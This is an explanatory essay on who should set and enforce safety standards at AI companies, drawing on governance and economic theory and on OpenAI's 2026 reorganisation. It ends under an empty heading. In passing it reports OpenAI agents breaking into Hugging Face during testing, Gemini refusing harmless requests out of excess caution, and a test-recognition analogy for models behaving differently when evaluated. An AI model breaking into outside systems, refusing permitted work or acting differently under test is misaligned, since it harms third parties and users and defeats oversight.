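# Who should set and enforce safety standards at AI companies: the people who build the products, or independent safety staff and outside bodies?

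## What safety staff do, and what keeping them apart can mean

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, employ safety staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from those models. The harms range from a chatbot giving a user instructions for a weapon to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) breaking into another company's systems. People disagree about where safety staff belong. Some think the people who build a product should set its safety standard, because they know it best and outsiders tend to obstruct the work. Others think people under pressure to release products cannot judge their own work, so they want safety staff to have separate managers and a board that listens to them, and outside bodies to have access to the models.

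In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, moved its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety work would now inform decisions about models earlier. Critics thought the teams would have less leverage to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The two claims are compatible because "safety" and "separate" can each mean several things.

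### Four jobs under one name

One job of safety staff is to build safeguards. Engineers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters in front of it, write software that monitors its actions, and confine it to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that isolate it further, and network barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

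Another task is to write the safety standard, which states the risk limit or test result a model must meet before the company trains it further, lets employees use it or releases it. OpenAI's main standard for dangerous capabilities is its Preparedness Framework. The company began to rewrite it in August 2026, after a model named Astra came near the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

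Testing whether a model meets the standard is a separate job. Testers give the model tasks and "red-team" it, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weak points. OpenAI, for example, directs teams of its strongest models to try to escape their security boundaries and reach the live internet.

Finally, someone has to decide whether a model ships. The right to make that decision is called release authority, and a person can build safeguards or run tests for years without having it.

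In practice, one team often does several of these jobs. The Next Web notes that Johannes Heidecke, who became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024, oversaw both alignment work (making models act as people intend) and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. But the jobs can be separated. Someone can consistently think that only a model's own engineers can build a good filter for it and that somebody else should test the filter.

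Decisions made before release also matter. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticised proposals that treat an AI model like a car, which is built, tested, and then either sent back or allowed onto the road. He argued that a finished model's behaviour under test is an unreliable guide to its behaviour in use. In one experiment with simulated organisms, a researcher measured each mutant's rate of reproduction in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones. Rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it ran. Korzekwa also argued that a capable model can do damage during development, before anyone has decided to release it.

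That second reason was largely a prediction in 2023. It came true on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which leaves unclear how many actually are.

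### Three meanings of separation

A company might exclude its safety staff from product development to stop them holding up the product. Managers leave them out of planning meetings, tell them about a launch once the date is fixed, and treat their findings as advice.

A company could also separate its safety staff for the opposite purpose, so that the people whose work they judge have no power over them. The safety staff are then an independent safety function. Because the two arrangements can look much the same on an organisation chart, the way to tell them apart is to check whether safety staff learn of a problem in time, and whether their objection reaches someone who can act on it and does not depend on the launch.

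The last meaning of keeping safety staff apart is keeping them off work that also makes models more capable. Some people want this because they fear such work speeds up the development of the systems they worry about. The line is hard to draw because the same work can improve both safety and capability. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it less likely to help with a crime, and it also makes the model a better product. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October 2026 that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, has "faithfulness to human intent" as its foundation. A model that understands what people want is safer in one respect and also easier to sell. A strict rule against such work would keep safety researchers away from much of what they need to understand.

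Chen and his critics could both have a point, given these meanings. Involving safety staff earlier in decisions addresses their exclusion, but their power to delay a product depends on their independence. A company can include safety staff more while making them less independent.

### Reporting lines and the three lines model

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's pay, budget and tasks and can dismiss them. If a tester's reporting line runs through the head of the product she tests, her bonus depends on someone who would like the product to pass. Under integrated safety, safety staff work inside research or product teams and report to the managers there. In an independent safety function, safety staff do not report to those managers. Their reporting line may still end at a chief executive who wants to release the product, which is why proposals for independence usually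 involve the board of directors.

The standard scheme in corporate governance for dividing up these roles is the three lines model. The people who make and sell the product form the first line and manage its risks as part of that work. Specialists, for example in risk management or compliance, form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company that checks whether the risk controls work and reports to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates the model to the late 1990s or early 2000s. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

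The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, maintains the best-known version of the three lines model. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, which explains the 2020 edition, treats the lines as roles that each organisation assigns for itself, so one team may combine first-line and second-line roles. The IIA's *Statements of Position* presents a revision of 8 July 2026, written mainly for boards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds that the core structure is intact and that second-line specialists support the first line but keep enough organisational separation to notice patterns and emerging risks.

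Safety staff at an AI company do not fit neatly into any one line. In Schuett's application of the model, the first line runs from the leader of a research project up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer, and the second consists mainly of the risk, legal and compliance teams. Technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line work, but he says they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he tentatively advises companies against giving them that work. In his view, a team's line depends on the power it holds, so lawyers who must ensure that the company complies with a law belong to the first line, while lawyers who only write opinions about it belong to the second.

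The IIA applies a similar test to risk specialists. It counts those who set limits or policy as part of management, even if they report directly to the board. By that test, a safety team that writes the standard and can veto a release is also part of management, so giving the team these powers makes it less independent. Its veto may be very useful, but someone else then has to check how the team uses it.

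The model has many critics, and Schuett reviews their objections. First-line staff have often had more to gain from profit than from caution. Second-line specialists may lack the skill to challenge the people they advise, or work so closely with them that they come to share their appetite for risk. This is a form of capture, in which overseers drift towards the interests of those they oversee. More layers also cost money and blur responsibility, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", as one study he quotes puts it.

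His reply is that these are faults of particular arrangements, which better design can reduce. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and he found no high-quality study of whether the whole model lowers risk. There is some support for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. This is a weak measure, because managers may feel safer after an audit even if the risk hasn't fallen. The model is more useful for asking who does what than as a proven remedy.

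### What independence depends on

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) bases internal auditors' independence on accountability to the governing body, unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference. For safety staff at an AI company, it is useful to ask more concretely who sets their pay and budget, who can dismiss them, what information they can see and whether they are free to publish.

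Pay can compromise a safety officer's independence even if she answers only to the board. If she holds much of her wealth in company shares, she still gains when a launch raises the share price. A safety team's budget includes computing power as well as salaries, because testing a frontier model uses the same scarce chips that train its successor. Whoever allocates the chips can therefore limit the team's work without giving it any instructions. Dismissal is the most direct form of control, so it matters whether a chief executive can remove the head of safety alone or needs the board's consent.

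Access to information is easy to overlook because second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them, a point Schuett takes from research on the model. Non-executive directors have the same problem because they work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. This is the main reason for giving them their own internal auditors.

Freedom to publish matters when everyone inside a company agrees and is wrong. Internal audit reports to management and the board, so if both want to release a model, a damning report goes no further unless someone is allowed to take it outside the company. A full account of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker or a competitor, so a sensible policy would allow delay and the removal of dangerous detail, but would not let the managers under criticism decide what to remove.

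Describing safety staff as simply "independent" or not leaves out most of this detail, because a team can do well on some of these points and badly on others. An outside auditor need not fear being fired by a product manager, but may lack context, and the company may refuse to share its unpublished research. A researcher inside a product team sees far more of the work but can say little in public.

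### Two errors and an exchange rate

The argument that it matters who writes the standard rests on arithmetic. Any standard for an AI model can err by letting something dangerous through or by blocking something harmless. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous and 999,000 harmless. It can choose between two filters. Filter A stops 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. Filter B stops 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones.

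| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that pass | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,990 | 49,950 |

Filter B prevents 90 more dangerous answers than filter A but makes 39,960 more wrongful refusals, or 444 for each additional dangerous answer prevented. Which filter is better depends on whether one dangerous answer is worse than 444 wrongful refusals.

Engineers can measure nearly everything in this calculation, and their measurements matter. If only 100 requests in the million were dangerous, the same two filters would let through 10 and 1, the gap in wrongful refusals would hardly change, and the break-even figure would rise to 4,444. Engineers can also build a third filter that does better on both counts, so that nobody has to choose between the first two. But they can't determine by measuring the filters how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to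 prevent one dangerous answer. That is a value judgment, and it depends on whether "dangerous" means a recipe for a nerve agent or a way to watch films without paying, and on whether the person refused wanted a joke or was a nurse with an urgent question about an overdose.

The people who might set the rate do not all notice both kinds of error. A customer whose request the filter refuses can complain or leave, and the product team will hear of it. The victim of a dangerous answer may never have used the product, and Korzekwa writes that the harm from failures in advanced AI falls almost entirely on people outside the companies. A product manager therefore has a reason to set the rate too low, while a safety officer whom the company judges only by the number of incidents has a reason to set it too high, because her figures leave out the nurse's wasted ten minutes.

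The same choice arises at every stage of a model's development, where safety measures cause delay and expense rather than refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and Constantin estimates that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 has a compute overhead of about 20%. Whether that is too much or too little depends on what preventing an incident is worth. CNA reported that the revised Model Spec includes "harm minimization" and faithfulness to human intent among its five core values. These two conflict whenever a user sincerely wants something risky, and OpenAI, which wrote the list, also decides when one overrides the other.

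## The argument that builders should set the safety standard

The people who build a model are the first to learn how much a safeguard reduces its usefulness and what else it breaks, so they have a claim to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a related argument in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, published in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in May 2024. He joined OpenAI in July 2026.

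When Ball wrote, OpenAI had just closed its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term dangers of very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) took a similar view of the closure, but Ball suspected the closure was healthy. He argued that in high-stakes engineering, a company that relies solely on a separate safety team usually ends up less safe. This argument is stronger than a complaint about delay because it should matter even to someone who cares only about preventing accidents.

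### Rivalry between safety teams and engineers

Ball first argues that when a company has an internal watchdog, engineers come to see the safety team as the other side ("us vs. them"). They collaborate with it less, and they and their managers start to discount its warnings, including the correct ones. He cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. On his reading of the inquiries, safety teams raised the problem and the rest of the organisation ignored their warnings, partly because it treated safety as a formality.

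One reader of Hyperdimensional rightly objected that these cases show the danger of ignoring a safety team but give no reason to think that having none is safer. Supporting Ball's conclusion would require comparing organisations that keep safety staff separate with organisations that spread them through the engineering teams, and counting how often each kind acted on a correct warning. Two accidents at one agency can't provide that comparison. A manager can also ignore an engineer inside a product team who raises the same doubt, and then perhaps nobody outside the team learns of it.

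Ball answered that he wanted safety "deeply integrated across every function of AI development" and did not oppose employing safety staff. The reader replied that OpenAI had closed the team because its leaders left in protest, not as part of a plan to integrate safety. The reader added that if a company can ignore its safety department, closing the department won't make it take safety more seriously. Ball pointed to OpenAI's statements that it was moving the team's members into other research groups. But moving people into a group doesn't guarantee that its managers will give them time for safety work.

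Ball also blames the rivalry on the safety team's attitude. Leike had written that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). Ball took this as a command, and thought that the leader of a team with such a grand task could easily come to believe that the whole company answered to him. That may be true of some safety leaders, but another reader pointed out that a team overstepping its charter is a personnel problem, which a company can solve by replacing people without giving up the team for good.

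They also disagreed about whom to believe. Ball gave little weight to people who had resigned or been fired after losing an internal power struggle. His critic answered that the staff who remained had shares to protect, while those who spoke out were risking theirs. Both groups had interests at stake, so their testimony settles little. Ball said concrete evidence would change his mind, such as one example of a model behaving as people worried about catastrophe had predicted, and he noted that OpenAI had so far had no notable safety incidents. That record is no longer very reassuring since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though the break-in alone doesn't show where safety staff should be placed.

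### Safety bureaucracies and Dekker's criticism

Ball also claims that separate safety teams become too narrow in their focus. They work outside most of a complex system and have so many objectives that, he argues, they eventually lose sight of some risk. He says this happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, where safety teams monitored regulatory compliance and employees' conduct but neglected the risks of the system as a whole. He adds that all the accidents he cites had several causes.

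To explain the theory behind this, Ball quotes Sidney Dekker, a professor of safety science at Griffith University in Australia. Dekker says that safety bureaucracies preoccupied with counting violations and incidents tend to turn safety from an ethical responsibility of the people doing the work into "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people".

In *Employees*, Dekker (2014) contrasts seeing workers as a problem to control with seeing them as a source of solutions. During the Second World War, American army pilots at every skill level reported making errors with their cockpit controls, and engineers concluded that they should change the equipment rather than the pilots. Dekker fears that safety management has since moved back towards controlling workers, through rules that people far from the work write and enforce.

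In one of Dekker's examples, a wildlife surveyor in Australia had to wear a hard hat in treeless fields, along with long sleeves, steel-capped boots and safety glasses. Dekker points out that in that climate the clothing may itself cause dehydration and heat stroke. He also cites BP, which warned two years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout that it had "too many risk processes", which had become too complicated to manage well. Dekker writes that the company celebrated its measurable safety successes while its understanding of the engineering risk, spread over a network of contractors, apparently eroded. This gives some support to Ball's reading of the accident, although it concerns an excess of procedures more than the place of a safety team.

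Dekker also reports a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found that the fewer incidents were reported, the higher the death rate tended to be. The correlation was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Dekker suggests that few reports may be a sign of bosses who don't want bad news. The correlation can't prove that, but it is a good reason to distrust a safety team that judges itself by a falling count of incidents. Dekker also cites a panel of construction safety experts that rated written safety plans, record-keeping and emergency planning among the least worthwhile measures. These ratings are informed opinion rather than measured effects.

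An AI company could easily make the same mistakes. A team might track how many evaluations it has completed, or what share of the dangerous requests on a fixed list a model refuses, while the model acquires an ability that the list doesn't cover. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) describe industries where minor injuries have stopped falling and large fatal accidents still come as a surprise.

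But Dekker recommends a balance between bureaucratic control and workers' own management of safety. He credits regulation and standardisation with large gains in safety during the twentieth century, and *The bureaucratization of safety* (Dekker, 2014) lists less harm and more transparency among the benefits of bureaucracy. He warns that experts may take a long run of success as proof that their methods carry no risk, and that exceptional skill often goes with greater risk-taking. He thinks large accidents in already very safe industries grow out of normal work, as production pressure and past success gradually reduce safety margins. He also wants organisations to keep the capacity to "say no in the face of acute production pressures". A product team close to its launch date is badly placed to do that by itself.

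Dekker mainly objects that outsiders don't understand the work. In remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, he says that being answerable to someone with no knowledge of the "messy, conflicted details" of a job may not help an organisation to learn. That objection applies to a compliance officer who has never used the model, but hardly to a tester who spends her weeks trying to break it, whoever her manager is. Ball admits that Dekker's distinction "falls down a bit" for Superalignment, because its members did core research.

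Moving the safety team might not even remove the bureaucracy. In *When safety science meets the practitioners*, Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen ask whether safety scientists' general knowledge displaces what practitioners know about their own systems, and suggest that reliance on self-regulation and international standards may be causing this. A product team that has to fill in the same forms for a regulator or a large customer will face that pressure too.

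### Research that serves safety and sales at once

Ball's argument about research begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and Ball calls it the key innovation that made ChatGPT a useful mass product. If the same work can be both safety research and product development, a company can't give all the safety work to one department and all the capability work to another. Ball notes that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team, because making AI more capable is everyone's job there, and he thinks safety should be everyone's job too.

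He is right that the two overlap, but his example also supports the other side. According to NDTV, Leike said in his farewell posts that his team had launched InstructGPT, which he called the first large language model trained with RLHF. By that account, an alignment team produced the technique that the product people needed. One of Ball's readers argued that a team with its own safety charter is worth having if it makes one significant contribution that researchers spread across other teams would have missed. Nobody can know whether a product team would have developed InstructGPT anyway, but the history of RLHF is still a poor reason to break up alignment teams.

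The overlap is also much smaller outside research. Ball puts automated red-teaming clearly on the safety side. Even when a technique serves both purposes, somebody still has to decide whether a particular model is fit for release. Safety research improves products, but that doesn't make the product manager the right person to decide.

One reader thought Ball had misunderstood Superalignment, which the reader described as a research project. The reader wrote that OpenAI's trust and safety team was closer to a watchdog. The same comment compared Superalignment to the group at Anthropic, another AI developer, that studies the inner workings of models and makes its own discoveries without policing anyone. Ball replied that Anthropic treats safety as a task for the whole company, and that this probably explains the quality of its work. A reader answered that a company can make safety everyone's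 concern and still pay a separate team to work on it. Anthropic seems to do both, which is why both sides could cite it.

Ball's remaining evidence is that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all moved safety staff into product-focused teams, and he asks why they would make the same choice. They may have learned that this arrangement works, but they were also competing for the same customers, and each had a reason to remove whatever slowed it down. Their shared choice is therefore weak evidence about which arrangement is safer.

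### Formal and real authority

The best argument for letting builders set the standard, which Ball makes only in passing, is that they know more about the product. An engineer knows which data went into a model, what changed last week and which alarming test result comes from a bug in the test. Dekker gives an example of what happens when a company loses such people. Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP had cut several thousand American jobs and contracted out its refining technology work, and many experienced engineers had left.

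In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model how this kind of knowledge affects who controls decisions. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent, such as a board of directors and the company's management, can carry out one of several projects. Neither knows at the start what any project is worth, but each can make an effort to find out. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could still overrule him.

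Let *B* be the value to the principal of her favourite project, and let α be the share of that value she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite. If she learns the facts with probability *E* and he learns them with probability *e*, then her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

Suppose the projects are plans for releasing a model. The best plan is worth 100 to the board, the product team's favourite is worth 80, and the team knows the facts 90% of the time. These numbers are invented. The table shows the board's expected gain when it keeps release authority and when it gives it to the team.

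| | Board decides | Product team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Board informed 10% of the time | 74.8 | 73 |
| Board informed 50% of the time | 86 | 77 |

A board that is rarely informed gains only 1.8 by keeping the decision, because it nearly always approves what the team proposes. If it were informed half the time, it would gain 9. This partly supports the builders, since taking away their formal right to decide changes little while they hold all the information. It also suggests giving the board its own source of information, such as safety staff who report to it.

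Timing matters for the same reason. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who only get involved once the documents arrive usually have to approve them, as do outside members of a thesis jury. Urgency and overload have a similar effect. A safety reviewer who first sees a model a week before its launch has very little real authority, even with a veto. Mark Chen's argument for bringing safety work into decisions earlier is strong on this point.

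Closer oversight also reduces the team's effort, because the team gains less from finding things out when the board overrules it more often. In the example, if the team's chance of knowing the facts fell from 90% to below 62%, the board would do worse with a 50% chance of being informed than it did with a 10% chance. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate whose aims differ a lot from his superior's may keep information from her, because she could use it to overrule him. Ball's "us vs. them" problem may therefore come partly from incentives, since engineers have a reason to tell safety staff less if those staff hold a veto. But engineers have that reason mainly when the two sides want different things, which is also when an ill-informed overseer is most dangerous. A safety team with a veto should therefore be able to run its own tests and read the engineers' results directly.

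Companies already divide decisions in roughly the way this reasoning suggests. Aghion and Tirole note that they often leave purchasing and manufacturing to a division, but traditionally keep decisions that affect the whole firm at the centre, since what a division prefers may not suit the rest of the company. Choosing how to build a filter looks like a decision for engineers, while releasing a frontier model looks more like one for the centre, because a serious incident would hurt every part of the company.

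Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop him later, at some loss. That might suit a new feature that a company can switch off the same afternoon, but it suits a dangerous model much less, because stopping the model later doesn't undo what it has already done. The principal in all these calculations is the firm, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as the firm cares about it.

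### Google's Gemini images

Ball's main example of a safety standard spoiling an AI product is Gemini, Google's AI model. In February 2024 its new image generator produced inaccurate historical pictures and refused some harmless requests. Ball wrote that Google had turned the model into an embarrassing caricature of left-wing online politics "in the name of AI safety and ethics". Blocking or distorting something harmless is the less discussed of the two ways a standard can fail, and in this case it was bad enough that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

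Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engineers had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. They had also tuned it to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, such as those for a particular type of person or a historical setting. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious" than Google had intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

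Raghavan doesn't say who set these standards or mention a separate safety team. He says the feature showed a range of people because Google has users all over the world and wanted the product to work well for them, which is a reason a product manager could give. The episode is good evidence that a badly tested standard can ruin a product. But the builders may well have chosen the standard themselves, so it is weak evidence that separate safety staff were at fault.

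Google's remedies don't support leaving more to the product team either. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff to expect structural changes, better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public (2024). A tester with a list of ordinary historical requests would probably have found the problem in an afternoon, whether or not she reported to the product manager. But she would have needed instructions to look for silly refusals and distortions as well as dangerous answers.

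### How much say safety staff should have

It is hard to name a writer who defends the much stronger position that safety staff should have no say at all over frontier products. Ball wants safety people spread through the teams that build models, but he also writes that "some centralized safety oversight is essential". Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, opposes licences for developing AI models, but he wants many more outside experts to have full access to models so that they can find and counter threats. In the discussion of Ball's essay, the closest anyone comes to the stronger position is a reader's comment that alignment staff make AI useless to prevent "imaginary harms".

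The position is still useful as an extreme case for working out when builders could safely decide alone. In the invented example, the board would lose nothing by letting the product team decide on releases if the team's favourite plan were always worth 100 to the board. The board's interests would also have to match those of everyone the model might harm, and safety staff would have to know nothing the builders didn't. A small team making a harmless tool may come close to meeting these conditions, but a company racing to release a model that can break into computer systems doesn't, because much of the possible harm falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

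Ball's position is much closer to his critics' than the quarrel over Superalignment suggests. Both agree that engineers should take responsibility for safety and that a company needs some central staff who look at safety as a whole. Ball's essay leaves open whether those staff could stop a release. If they could, the remaining disagreement is about who appoints them, what they can see and how many there should be. If they could only advise, a manager who wants to launch can overrule them, and Ball's own shuttle examples show that this can end in disaster.

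Ball's job at OpenAI bears on the same question. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) announced his appointment for 6 July. Ball told Axios that his new team would work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). According to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks people who move between government and industry, the team reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. That places it outside the product teams. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode from before he started, Ball said that companies will increasingly make their most consequential decisions before any public release, when rules that apply only at release don't cover them. That would give people inside a company more power and make it more important to decide who can overrule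 them.

Near the end of his 2024 essay, Ball raises a political problem. People want different things from AI, some of what they want harms others, and someone has to set the limits. He thinks it is absurd to expect one team at one company to solve this problem, and he wants the whole company, and eventually all of society, to work on it. He was criticizing Superalignment, but his objection applies equally to a product team that sets its own safety standard.

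## The argument for safety staff with independent authority

A product team's engineers can often tell when an alarming test result comes from a bug in the test, but they also have a reason to look for such bugs. Suppose a test suggests, a week before launch, that a new model can help with a cyberattack. An engineer rereads the logs, finds that the test scored one answer wrongly and corrects the score. She doesn't reread the logs of the forty tests the model passed, where a bug could equally have hidden a danger, because nothing about them looked odd and she has a launch to prepare. Even if every correction is right, checking only the alarming results can make the model look safer than it is.

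The argument for independence applies even if engineers are honest. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that the people who develop a model often run the tests during its training themselves. They have strong incentives to develop and deploy it quickly, so they might play down worrying results, "consciously or not". He has the same concern about promises to pause. When he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their safety frameworks to pause if their safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the measures have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

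### How rewards for shipping affect safety work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how pay can distort the work of someone who means well. When an employer can measure some of an employee's tasks much better than others, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for instance, teachers have a reason to drill the tested skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity.

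An AI company can measure usefulness fairly well by counting users, revenue and days to launch. Safety is harder to measure, because a year without incidents may reflect careful work or luck, and harm may be discovered long after the people responsible have collected their bonuses.

A small version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows how strong the effect can be. An engineer divides her effort between usefulness, *u*, and safety, *s*. She gets a reward *a* for each unit of effort on usefulness. Nobody pays her for safety, but she cares about it, and *b* is the value she puts on each unit of effort there. Her effort costs her ½*u*² + ½*s*² + *c* × *u* × *s*, where *c* is positive if work on one task makes work on the other more of a burden. She does best for herself by putting this much effort into safety:

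*s* = (*b* − *c* × *a*) / (1 − *c*²)

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, her effort changes with the reward as follows.

| Reward for usefulness | Effort on usefulness | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling the reward ends her safety work, although she cares about safety as much as before.

A company often can't solve this problem by measuring safety better. It could instead weaken the reward for usefulness, and Holmström and Milgrom show that a flat wage can be best when the unmeasured task is essential. Their other remedy is to give one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives. This is a good economic reason for having separate safety staff. The engineers can keep their launch bonus, while the testers earn a salary that doesn't depend on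 the launch. Paying the testers partly in company shares would undo some of that independence.

All of this assumes that *c* is positive. If *c* were −0.5, work on usefulness would make safety work easier, and doubling the reward would raise the engineer's effort on safety from 2 to 2.67. Dean Ball's favourite example, training on human feedback, probably fits this case, because the same work made models safer and easier to sell. But a week spent trying to break a finished model doesn't bring its launch forward. The multitask result therefore supports separating testing and release decisions from product work much more than it supports separating research.

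### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

A tester on a flat salary has no financial reason to approve a model too easily, but none to search hard for problems either. Courts deal with a similar problem by having a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each look for evidence on one side. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an economic explanation of why this can work better than hiring one neutral person.

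*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the theory. In the theory, a decision maker hires people to look for evidence but can't verify how hard they try. She also can't write a contract that pays for evidence, because an outsider couldn't verify it. She can only make their pay depend on her decision, which everyone can see. This makes it hard to reward a neutral investigator for his work. If he finds evidence both for and against a change, the two cancel out and the decision maker leaves things as they are, just as she would if he had found nothing.

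Suppose a company has given a new model to a few customers for limited testing. Its board can release the model to everyone, withdraw it, or continue the limited testing. One inquiry looks for evidence in favour of release and another looks for evidence against it. Each costs 1 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. The board continues the limited testing unless exactly one inquiry finds evidence. These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic follows from the theory's assumptions.

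In the first case, a single investigator earns a reward whenever the board makes a change in either direction. If he makes only one inquiry, the chance of a change is 0.4. If he makes both, the board makes a change only if one succeeds and the other fails, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second inquiry therefore raises his chance of payment by only 0.08. Since it costs him 1, he needs a reward of at least 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 to make it worthwhile. The company pays that reward 48% of the time, so it spends 6 on average for two inquiries that cost 2 in total.

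Now suppose the company hires two advocates, and each earns a reward only if her side wins. An advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A reward of 1 / 0.24, or about 4.17, is enough to make her search. On average each advocate receives 1, so the company pays 2 in all and gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

The saving depends on how easy evidence is to find.

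| Chance that an inquiry finds evidence | Average cost of one investigator | Average cost of two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.67 | 2 |
| 40% | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | No reward is large enough | 2 |

At 50%, the second inquiry is as likely to cancel the result of the first as to produce a change by itself, so the investigator has no reason to make it. Advocates are therefore most valuable when there is plenty to find on both sides. That seems true of frontier models, which usually have both impressive uses and some worrying test results.

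These figures also make the single investigator look better than he should, because they assume that he commits to both inquiries in advance. If he can see the first result before deciding whether to continue, he will stop as soon as he finds anything, because his reward is then certain and a second inquiry would cut his chance of getting it to 60%. A product manager who has just learned that customers love the model is in much the same position.

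The result may not depend on paying people according to the decision that is made. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that base pay on both the decision and the information people provide. It also finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

### Who should search first

Research on a model takes time, and one side may find its evidence before the other. If the builders quickly make a good case for release, an advocate against release can no longer get the model withdrawn. The best she can do is keep it in limited testing, and if she earns nothing for that, she will stop looking for evidence. Beniers and colleagues show that the company then has to pay both advocates when the model stays in limited testing, as well as when they win. This is expensive, because an advocate can sometimes collect the payment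 for limited testing without doing any work.

Suppose, for example, that there is something to find on each side 80% of the time, and that one round of searching finds it half the time if it exists. An advocate's chance of success is again 40% in the first round, but only a third in the second if she found nothing in the first. To keep both advocates searching for two rounds, the company has to offer each of them 3 if nothing changes and 6 if her side wins. It then pays the two of them a total of 6 on average for work that costs 3.2.

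The company can save money by making the two sides take turns. The builders search for evidence first, and the company sets the safety advocate's reward once it knows what they have found. She earns the reward by keeping the model in limited testing if the builders have made a case, or by getting it withdrawn if they haven't. This cuts the company's average bill from 6 to 3.6, but the decision takes four rounds instead of two. Giving each side only one round would bring the total back to two, but the company would collect less evidence.

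A release review at an AI company is much like this, since the builders present a model and the reviewers respond. Beniers and colleagues give the example of a government budget, where ministries argue for spending and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. If the company gives the reviewers only a few days at the end, the review becomes the quick version of taking turns, and the missing evidence will be mostly about safety.

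The best order may also depend on what the board would do without any evidence. Beniers and colleagues note that when there are only two options, a decision maker who leans towards the status quo should ask for the case for change first. Until someone makes that case, arguments against change can't affect her decision. By the same reasoning, a board that will release a model unless it hears a good objection should start by asking its safety staff.

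### Hidden evidence and partial judges

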